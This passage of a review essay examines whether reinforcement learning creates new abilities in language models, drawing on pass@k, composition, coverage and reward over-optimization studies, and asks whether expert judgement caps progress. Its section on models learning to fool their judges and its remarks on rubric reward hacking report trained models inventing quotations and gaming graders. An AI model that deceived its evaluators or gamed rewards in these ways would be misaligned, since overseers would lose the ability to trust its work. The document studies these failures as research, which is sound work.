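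The limit on answer length makes these results less dramatic. The problems could in principle be solved one step at a time, and the starting models failed largely because they reached that limit. But the shortcuts were new, and a more compact method is useful on tasks long enough to exhaust a model's limits.

### Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first

The usual order of post-training may explain some of the evidence for amplification. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They trained some copies directly with RL on mathematics problems and gave others SFT first.

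After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised pass@1 on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 rose as well. When SFT came first, pass@32 rose during SFT and then fell slightly during RL, while pass@1 kept improving. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL narrows a model's range only when it follows SFT. They suggest that a model that has seen solutions to the training problems mostly refines them, while one that hasn't must find its own.

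Their results don't show that direct RL takes a model further. From 10 billion tokens onwards, the models trained by direct RL, by SFT alone and by SFT followed by RL all reached about the same pass@32. Direct RL's single stage produced the gain that SFT produced in the usual order. When SFT used about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, it beat direct RL at pass@32. Thirty-two attempts is also few for this question, since some base models overtook their trained versions only after hundreds. Some runs from the earliest copies didn't improve at all, so the published averages for those copies exclude them.

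Direct RL helped less on harder competition problems. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores before and after RL, but not the gain from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning data to the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining increased that gain substantially. The gain from RL therefore depended more on the relevance of the pretraining data than on the size of the model.

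### Training for longer

Liu and colleagues introduced the ProRL training recipe in 2025 because they thought earlier runs were too short. ProRL keeps a penalty for drifting from a reference model but periodically resets that reference, and it includes other measures to stop the model from settling on a few kinds of answer. Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged training lets the model solve some problems that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling.

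*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim question by question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. They compared two ProRL models with their common starting model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, code, logic and factual knowledge. Each model had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Sampling luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain this difference.

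Most of the 48 gains were outside mathematics. On a few puzzles, including one kind of graph coloring, the first ProRL model still led the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. On another graph-coloring test, it answered 96% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

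Prolonged training therefore added some abilities, but in these tests the model lost more abilities than it gained. Wu and colleagues found smaller net losses in four other RL-trained models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The ProRL models also started from a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek R1's solutions, and Bansal and colleagues would expect RL to narrow the range of questions such a model can solve. In a separate comparison, SFT on the same mathematics data maintained or widened the range of solved questions on all six tests, while RL narrowed it on four.

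### A search agent

Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check exactly. *KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) applied RL to work closer to an office job. Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to answer questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. The two training tasks were identifying something that meets several conditions and writing reports from biomedical abstracts. A checklist of required facts, similar to a rubric, determined each answer's score.

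The trained agent also improved on four tasks outside its training, such as calculating figures from financial reports and gathering customers' concerns from a company's internal notes. With three parallel attempts, its overall quality exceeded that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with ten it matched Claude Opus 4.6. *KARL* presents the results as evidence that RL did more than sharpen the starting model's existing abilities. The comparison with Claude is not evidence for this, because Claude was not the starting model. The improvement on untrained tasks is better evidence, because the agent had to use its search skills on kinds of questions it had not practiced.

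### When composition fails

Other researchers have tried to teach composition and failed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practiced separate mathematical skills with RL often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill but nearly always failed when a problem required two together. This agrees with the result that RL on single functions taught Llama very little about combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practicing separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practicing combined tasks does improve the separate skills.

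Training on combined problems usually helps. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving one required the answer to the other. Including these pairs in RL raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

The new abilities stay close to the skills they combine, though. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports on a model that learned to write programs simulating moving objects. Its success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70% on unfamiliar combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practiced on and to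 write expressions with unfamiliar structures, but remained weak at some lopsided structures.

*Select and Improve* (2026) contradicts Yuan and colleagues more directly. Its models could solve each part of a chained algebra problem separately, and were then trained with RL on chains of three to five parts. RL improved the models substantially if earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two parts, but not at all if it hadn't. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 32 billion parameters that wrote short programs. SFT taught the models to combine operations, and RL maintained this skill but did not extend it to more complex combinations.

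Differences in the training problems may explain much of the conflict. Yuan and colleagues ran RL on pairs, which their starting model sometimes solved, whereas the models in *Select and Improve* were trained directly on longer chains and may never have received a reward.

### Two measurements and three regimes

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL creates new abilities depends on the state of the base model for each task. Qu proposes two tests of that state. The first is whether the model ever writes a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. The second is whether it can carry out each component skill when told which step to perform and given what the step requires. The score on the second test is that of the weakest skill, because one unreliable step can spoil a solution.

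If the model has the components and sometimes writes complete solutions, the task is in the amplification regime, and RL mainly makes those solutions more frequent. If it has the components but practically never combines them correctly, the task is composition-limited, and RL can teach something new only if a complete solution appears often enough to earn a reward. If the model lacks the components too, the task is acquisition-limited, and the model must first gain the missing skills some other way. Qu treats the boundaries between these regimes as gradual.

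Qu tested the idea on three small models, using two operations on five-digit strings. The first, F, moves the first digit to the end, and the second, G, adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu taught some copies of each model only F and others both F and G, then trained some of these copies on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. All the copies then went through the same RL, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows pass@1 on new combined problems before and after RL.

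| Training before RL | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

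The two Qwen models that had learned F and G separately performed both almost perfectly, but RL taught the models nothing about combining the two. After training on 100 combined examples, the models solved a few problems, and RL then raised pass@1 to 45% for one model and 31% for the other. Their pass@64 also rose, from 18% to 48% and from 7% to 32% respectively, so RL increased the range of problems they could solve as well as their reliability.

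Before RL, Gemma solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but the training logs showed that it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were enough for it to start learning composition. A base model's complete failure on a test therefore doesn't prove that RL had no correct answers to reinforce.

The component score predicted less than the framework suggests. The models that learned F and then studied 300 combined examples still failed almost every time on G alone, but they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and RL improved these models. Qu acknowledges that the component score may add nothing to a forecast based on complete solutions. The models were also small and the task was a toy, so the evidence better supports using the regimes to explain conflicting results than to predict what RL will do in law or medicine.

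### Coverage and practical reach

The theory of coverage explains why complete solutions matter so much. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare a model π̂ with a target π, such as the answers of a skilled specialist. They define

Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

where the answers y come from the target. This is the share of the specialist's answers that the model gives at least N times less often than the specialist does, so a lower number is better. Suppose a specialist always gives the one correct answer. On 90% of questions, the model also gives it three times in ten, but on the rest it does so only once in 10,000 attempts. The ratios are about 3 and 10,000, so Cov_100 is 10%. Someone who picked the best of 100 attempts would find the correct answer to nearly all of the easier questions and to about 1% of the others.

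Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for this method of picking the best of N attempts. For RL, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary". That caution is justified because RL changes the model during training. Success on pairs of functions made success on chains of five more likely, so a model's coverage of a hard problem can improve before the model has ever solved it.

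They also show that pretraining on next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage of whatever the data covers well. However, average prediction error, the usual measure of pretraining, can be a poor guide to coverage. In one of their experiments, a closely related measure kept improving while coverage got worse. A developer who picked the base model with the lowest prediction error might therefore choose one that gives RL less to build on.

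Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use a similar idea to define what counts as new. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so strictly speaking it could always have written any answer. They therefore consider its "accessible support", the behaviors it can produce in practice within limits on sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviors within this set more reliable, and creation enlarges the set.

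Their mathematics uses the idea of free energy from physics. RL and SFT both shift a model's probabilities away from a starting distribution, RL using rewards and SFT using examples. So neither method is inherently limited to eliciting abilities the model already has. RL that stays close to the starting model mostly elicits existing abilities, while SFT on examples with new information can create new ones.

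Li and Liu focus particularly on answers behind a barrier, a series of unlikely steps that must all go right. If a solution takes five steps and the model gets each right 5% of the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 3.2 million tries. If someone checks every step and keeps the correct ones, each step takes about 20 tries, or about 100 in all. Li and Liu argue that crossing such barriers requires changing how the model produces its attempts, for example through search, rewards for intermediate steps or tool use.

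A drawback of their definition is that the answer depends on how many attempts the model gets. A solution that turns up once in 5,000 attempts will probably not appear in 100 samples but almost certainly will in 100,000. A claim that RL created an ability therefore means little without the number of attempts used to test it.

### Mid-training as preparation

If RL needs existing behaviors to build on, developers can train them into the model beforehand. Qu argues that the purpose of mid-training is to put a model into a state from which RL can improve it, and that aiming for a high score before RL is a poor substitute. Qu cites evidence that checkpoints with better scores after SFT can end up worse after RL. Qu also describes work which found that models without habits such as checking their work and backtracking improved less under RL, until they were pretrained further on text full of those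 habits.

The arrangement of the pretraining data also matters. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often one contraction followed another in that data. When these sequences were rare, RL produced few shortcuts, even in a run whose data had as many contractions overall as a run that did produce shortcuts. Similarly, a medical textbook that explains tests and treatments in separate chapters might prepare a model less well than case histories in which tests lead to treatments.

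This makes it harder to tell which stage produced the improvement. In Qu's experiment, the Qwen models that could already perform both operations gained nothing from RL until they had been trained on examples that combined them. After 100 such examples, most of the improvement came from RL, but after 300, one of the two models already had a pass@1 of 75% before RL began. Comparing the models only before and after RL would miss what the examples contributed.

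### How to settle a disputed case

A developer might say that RL taught a model to structure a kind of company merger that its base model could not. To test this, the base model should attempt the same problems many times before RL, under the same length limit. Specialists would check the successful attempts for sound reasoning, to rule out luck. They would also test each component skill separately, such as calculating the tax owed or identifying the required approvals.

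Qu suggests another measurement, which is to give the base model the first t steps of a correct solution and see how often it completes the rest. The gap is

G(t) = H(t) − H(0)

where H(t) is the success rate with t steps supplied and H(0) is the rate with no help. If a model goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding half the time once someone has written the opening step, its difficulty is probably in choosing how to begin. If it still fails with most of the solution in front of it, it probably lacks a skill needed near the end.

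After RL, the developer would repeat the attempts and count gains and losses question by question, as Wu and colleagues did. Training another copy of the base model by RFT on the same problems would also help. If that copy did as well as the RL-trained model, imitating the base model's own successes would be enough to explain the gain.

Testing whether a base model can already solve a problem takes many attempts. If the model fails n times in a row, we can be roughly 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below 3/n, which is about 0.3% for 1,024 failures. A model with a 0.3% chance would still have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 800 attempts during RL. Researchers should therefore sample the base model at least as heavily as RL does, include the training problems, and check the training logs for the first success. The case for a new ability would be strong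 if the base model had the component skills but never combined them in that many samples, and the trained model then combined them repeatedly on new problems.

### Scores and examples from experts

The three regimes call for different kinds of help from experts. If a model sometimes writes a good merger plan, experts can improve the model just by scoring its attempts. If it knows the tax rules and the approval rules but never combines them, scoring complete plans may not help it learn, because every attempt fails. Experts can instead score the intermediate steps, set simpler problems that require only two of the skills, or write a few complete plans themselves. If the model doesn't know the tax rules, someone has to supply them through examples, further training text or a tool for looking them up.

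A model may not need many examples to learn what it is missing. Qu's models needed only 100 when they already knew both operations, although real professional skills would surely take more. The content of the examples also matters. Ma and Anand found that a handful of examples worked if they required several operations, while ten times as many had no effect if they allowed a shortcut. A lawyer's time may therefore be better spent on one case in which tax and employment law interact than on ten that a model could solve using only one of them.

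In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, however, SFT on mathematics examples lowered scores on general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct RL left them almost unchanged. Averaging the two kinds of update at every step preserved the general abilities and gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one example per problem, but its pass@1 was lower than that of either SFT or direct RL. Developers whose models get only one attempt per question might prefer to train on the experts' examples first and use their scores afterwards.

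## The view that human judgement sets a ceiling

Experts can reward good work only if they recognize it. David Silver, who helped create the game-playing program AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (RL), argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that this limits how far expert feedback can take a model.

An expert who rates a model's advice usually does so before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement". They write that relying on it usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the model can't discover better strategies that the rater underappreciates. They argue that the reward has to come from consequences in the world to get past this ceiling. For example, a panel of trainers might dislike an unusual exercise program even though people who follow it end up with lower resting heart rates.

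In their historical example, a model that learned from expert answers 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and one that learned from them 1,000 years ago might have reasoned in theistic terms. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and observing the results. Raters who held the old view would presumably have marked down the new one.

In RLHF, the ceiling is the point where the panel's judgements stop favoring the better answer. Even a slight lean in those judgements matters, because RL amplifies it. If experts pick the better of two answers 55% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.2. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, RL then raises the odds of the better answer about sevenfold. If they pick it only 45% of the time, RL lowers the odds about sevenfold, and at 50% the odds don't change.

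### What the argument concedes

Silver and Sutton allow that models can be better than average. They accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities "to a competent level", and they credit models trained on human examples and preferences with solving physics problems and diagnosing medical issues. Their argument about raters also allows for a model to surpass the best person who wrote its examples. For example, an editor who has never written a novel could reward one better than any in the training data.

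In one passage they go further and write that agents trained this way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This doesn't follow from the argument about raters, which only rules out dependable progress past what the rater can appreciate. A mathematician can recognize a new proof as correct, and an engineer can see that a new design uses fewer parts.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

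The main reply to Silver and Sutton is that people can often judge work they couldn't have produced. A Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. Computer scientists call this difference in effort the generation-verification gap. Where the gap is wide, the ceiling set by human judgement is far above what the judges could produce themselves.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use the gap to explain a puzzle about RLHF. A reward model learns from human comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do. Developers could skip it and use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods give the same result under idealized conditions, the most important being that the reward model and the language model can represent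 exactly the same set of preferences.

In practice, the longer route worked better. The researchers first trained small open models to summarize posts by running DPO on human comparisons. They then trained a reward model on the same comparisons, generated 25 new summaries per post with the language model, and ran DPO again on the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. This second method, called online training, had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the first, as judged by GPT-4o. The advantage was about the same whether they used all the human comparisons or only a fraction.

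The researchers tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so more prompts alone didn't explain the benefit. The explanation that best fit the results was that a model that judges summaries well can be simpler than one that writes them well, and so can be learned from fewer examples. RL then only has to search among the writing models whose summaries a simple judging model would rate highly. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the language model.

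If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which need almost no planning. Online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a person's reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A judge needs to know the reference summary to apply this score, and a writer who knew it could just copy it. Online training brought no improvement. Another pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the models had not reached the maximum.

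These experiments show how RL can get more out of a fixed set of human judgements. They are only indirect evidence about people, since they measure the gap between what a network needs to learn in order to judge and what it needs to learn in order to write. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve.

### Where the gap closes

Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on long tasks that require planning, and no advantage if human comparisons are unlimited. But longer tasks can also be harder for a human judge to check. Checking an answer is easiest, compared with producing it, when the answer contains the evidence needed to assess it, as with a completed Sudoku, a program that runs or a proof that a computer can check.

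The gap between judging an answer and writing one is much narrower when the judge has to know the answer already. A doctor can't tell whether a dose is right without knowing the correct dose. Omissions are also hard to judge. To be sure that a legal memo has missed no relevant case, a lawyer may have to repeat the research. The evidence needed to judge a business strategy may not exist for years.

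Many professional tasks combine easy and hard judgements. A tax lawyer can tell within minutes whether a memo is clear, but may need a day to check whether it is complete. If the lawyer has ten minutes per memo, the ratings will mostly reflect clarity, and RL will improve clarity much more than completeness.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimizing against the reward model can also stop progress before training reaches the limit of what experts can recognize. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then optimized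 language models against the smaller reward models while tracking the large model's scores.

The small judge's score kept rising, but the large judge's score rose and then fell. They described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best of n: true score = d(a − b·d)

RL: true score = d(a − b·log d)

Here a reflects how quickly optimization helps at first, and b how strongly errors build up. Best of n means generating n answers and keeping the one the small judge scores highest. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, or the best of about 150 answers. By d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

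Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The penalty for drifting had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the peak, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. A larger language model gained less from training but did not over-optimize more.

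Imperfect judges don't always cause a fall. If a judge overrates every answer by the same amount, the ranking stays correct, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Purely random errors can also be harmless. Gao and colleagues show that when true quality and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, the real share of an apparent gain is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

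If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, and true quality keeps rising. True quality falls only if the errors follow some other pattern, such as a judge overrating a particular trick more and more as the model uses it. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the judge's accuracy among the best answers matters most. This strengthens the case for a ceiling, because experts probably find excellent answers the hardest to tell apart.

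More feedback raises the peak only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain. Leaving out a factor for how well comparisons carry over between prompts, it is roughly

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log M})

where σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. When K is the smaller term, more comparisons don't help until the model is allowed to move further. When log M is the smaller term, further movement risks over-optimization. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the second limit by only about 22%. The proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, which isn't true of real answers. Even so, the same square-root and logarithm pattern closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons,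 in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model acted as the true judge.

Over-optimization happens with rubrics as well as with learned reward models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar rise and fall with medical and science rubrics, and *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that graders gave answers credit for required content they didn't contain.

These studies all compare a weaker judge with a stronger one, and show what happens when the reward misrepresents the experts. A developer can partly fix that with a better reward model or fresh judgements. Silver and Sutton raise the deeper problem that the experts themselves may be wrong. Testing for that requires tasks where researchers know the right answer and the judges don't.

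### Whether models learn to fool their judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers already knew which answers were correct.

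After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for story answers, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points for programs, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often, by up to 24 points for stories and 18 for programs. The trained models invented supporting quotations and wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' simple tests.

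The experiment had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut each story, typically about 5,000 tokens long, to fewer than 500. About 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

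Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the two story settings with a newer model, full stories for both the language model and the reward model, and a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen's group replied that the missing information was part of the design, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full stories either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model.

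The original results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but they illustrate what can happen when neither the model nor the judge has the facts, since training can then reward only persuasive argument. The repeat experiment shows that the same kind of training can greatly improve accuracy when both have the facts. It doesn't show whose access to the full story mattered more, because the researchers restored it to both at once.

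### Running short of hard tasks

Experts can also run out of things to teach. The Information's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* describes a linguistics specialist who helped train OpenAI's o3 and could find three or four tasks a week that it failed. By late 2025, with GPT-5, the specialist could find only one or two. This is one person's experience in one field, but newer models have probably made such tasks harder to find.

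The shortage matters because a model learns nothing in RL from a task it always gets right or always gets wrong. Each useful task also costs twice as much if a specialist finds half as many per week.

One response is to recruit narrower specialists. For the test Humanity's Last Exam, experts from around the world wrote and reviewed questions meant to reveal what AI could not yet do, according to Texas A&M (2026). Each question had to have a single verifiable answer, so an expert was needed to write it but not to judge the model's attempts. Open-ended work is harder, because the specialist has to find a task the model does badly and explain what a better answer would look like.

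The linguist who couldn't find a task that defeated the model may still have been able to tell a good analysis from a bad one. A model reaches the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe when the specialist can't see the errors that remain in its answers or how the answers could be improved.

### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton propose replacing the expert's opinion with measurements of what happens. They list dozens of possible signals, including exam results, energy consumption, sales and error rates. People can still supply the reward, provided they report a consequence. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

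The approach has worked best where consequences are quick and easy to observe. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a later system for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with proof-checking software. Both systems could try something no expert would have recommended and find out whether it worked.

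Most professional work gives slower and noisier results. If a new treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 55%, a conventional trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By contrast, an expert can give an opinion on the treatment plan in minutes. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials and other physical tests take time, and suggest that this may slow AI's self-improvement.

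A model can also exploit an outcome measure. A tutoring model rewarded for exam results might teach tricks for passing the exam, and a marketing model rewarded for sales might write misleading advertisements. Silver and Sutton propose a reward that combines several signals according to the user's goal, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This relies on human judgement again, although the user can now see some of the consequences. Seeing some of them isn't always enough. A user may be pleased with bad financial advice for years, and Chandna and colleagues note that optimizing for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

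Both researchers have started companies to pursue learning from experience. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence plans to do without pretraining, Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of its investors. Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed argues that artificial training data doesn't remove the human bottleneck, because experts still have to decide which data is good. Engineers training a drone to navigate by echolocation, for instance, would first have to work out what the right data looked like, unless the drone learned from its own flights. Sutton adds that prior knowledge need not conflict with learning from experience. A developer could therefore keep using both pretraining and expert feedback, and train on outcomes where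 experts are least reliable.

### Experts assisted by models

Another way to raise the ceiling is to help experts judge better. A second model can search an answer for mistakes and show the expert where to look, which helps because confirming an error is often easier than finding it.

For example, an expert working alone might notice a hidden flaw 20% of the time. An assistant might point out 60% of the flaws that the expert misses, and the expert might confirm 90% of those. The chance of catching the flaw rises to

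0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.63

If a flawed but impressive answer earns 1 when the expert misses the flaw and 0 otherwise, its average reward is 0.8 without the assistant and about 0.37 with it. RL would therefore favor the flawed answer over an honest one worth 0.6 without the assistant, but favor the honest one with it, even though the expert's own knowledge hasn't changed.

The closest evidence comes from replacing weak model judges with stronger ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked the rubric items that a judge had newly credited during medical training. The share that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a much better one. The three stronger models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so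 an expert might reasonably leave much of the routine checking to these models.

Training with the stronger judge didn't solve everything. Model judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but those that assessed answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained model covered more of the listed points but had become less accurate and less concise. An assistant that only checks an expert's list would miss this, so it also has to look for problems that nobody thought to list.

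Mahmoud and colleagues used only models as judges, and an expert assisted by a model could do better or worse than the model alone. The expert might reject a false alarm that a model would accept, or trust the assistant too much and stop looking for errors. The assistant may also share blind spots with the model it is checking, especially if the two have similar training. Developers can test for this by planting known errors in answers and comparing how many of them experts find with and without help. But they can only plant errors that someone already knows how to recognize.

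## Experiments that used expert judgement as the reward

A smaller group of experiments rewarded answers that a judge thought were good, instead of relying on a computer check like most of the experiments described so far. This is closer to what developers do with expert feedback. The trained models showed large gains over their starting models, but researchers usually made no other comparison. The judges were also often paid labelers or other language models rather than specialists.

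### Summaries and instructions

*Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020) gave an early clear result. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts that already included short summaries by the posters. They used RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and fitted the reward model to about 65,000 comparisons by paid labelers.

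Labelers preferred the summaries of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. A model about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters won 43% of these comparisons. The trained models wrote longer summaries, but the researchers estimated that length accounted for only about 5 percentage points of the preference.

This is good evidence against the view that models can only be average. The imitator did slightly worse than the people it imitated, roughly as the argument from imitation implies, while the model trained on judgements did better than they did on average. The result doesn't show that this model surpassed the best of them. The posters were ordinary users summarizing their own posts, and a professional editor would have been harder to beat. The labelers weren't specialists either, although they agreed with the researchers'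 choices 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

InstructGPT extended the method to a wide range of customer requests, with about 40 contractors as judges. These labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When the researchers put examples of good answers in GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71%. In the Bradley–Terry model, those percentages correspond to leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 points. A better prompt therefore closed roughly half the gap, which shows that GPT-3 could already do much of what the labelers wanted when given examples.

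InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have used only the supplied text. These comparisons show that its usual answers were much better than its base model's, but not how they compared with those of skilled human writers.

### A stronger model in the expert's place

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to train a language model when experts can judge its work well but have time to judge only a little of it. They used a strong language model in place of human experts and a much weaker one as the trainee, so that the gap between them would resemble the gap between a specialist and the model that specialist helps train.

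In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 graded them, with instructions to write a detailed critique and then give a score out of 100. The instructions described a judge who values logical coherence and generally dislikes clichés and explicit philosophical musings. In the other experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment for each, limited to what one researcher could complete in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 graded these plans on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median researcher in the field and 100 meant the work of a world-class one.

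Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. These gains required on the order of 100,000 grades per task. They then treated each gain as the maximum, and measured how much of it cheaper methods could recover:

gain recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score)

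The simplest alternative was to have a copy of the starting model do the grading, using the expert's instructions. This recovered 8% of the gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for research plans (about 7 points). Both figures still depended on the expert checking the trained model's work every 50 to 100 training steps, so that the researchers could pick the version from before its true score began to fall. Rewriting the model's instructions based on the expert's comments, without any training, recovered none of the gain for stories and 25% for research plans.

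In their main method, the model trained against the weak grader until the expert's checks revealed over-optimization. The researchers then paused training, had the expert comment on a sample of the model's current work, used the comments to improve the weak grader, and repeated the process.

The researchers tried two ways of improving the grader. The first changed only its instructions. The expert model compared ten of its own critiques with the weak grader's and wrote a rubric to correct the differences. The researchers generated up to 20 such rubrics, kept the three that best matched the expert on other answers, and averaged their scores. The second method fine-tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, using a fresh batch of them after every few hundred steps of RL.

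| Grader used during RL | Gain recovered, stories | Gain recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, unchanged | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader with rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weak grader fine-tuned on small batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Weak grader fine-tuned on large batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

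The rubrics helped greatly with stories but not with research plans, where the unchanged grader did slightly better. In both tasks, most of the improvement came in the first round. Ye and Benton think that once a model has been optimized against a grader, new instructions become less and less able to correct the grader's judgement. Fine-tuning the grader worked much better, provided the first batch contained thousands of critiques. With too few, fine-tuning reduced the grader's agreement with the expert.

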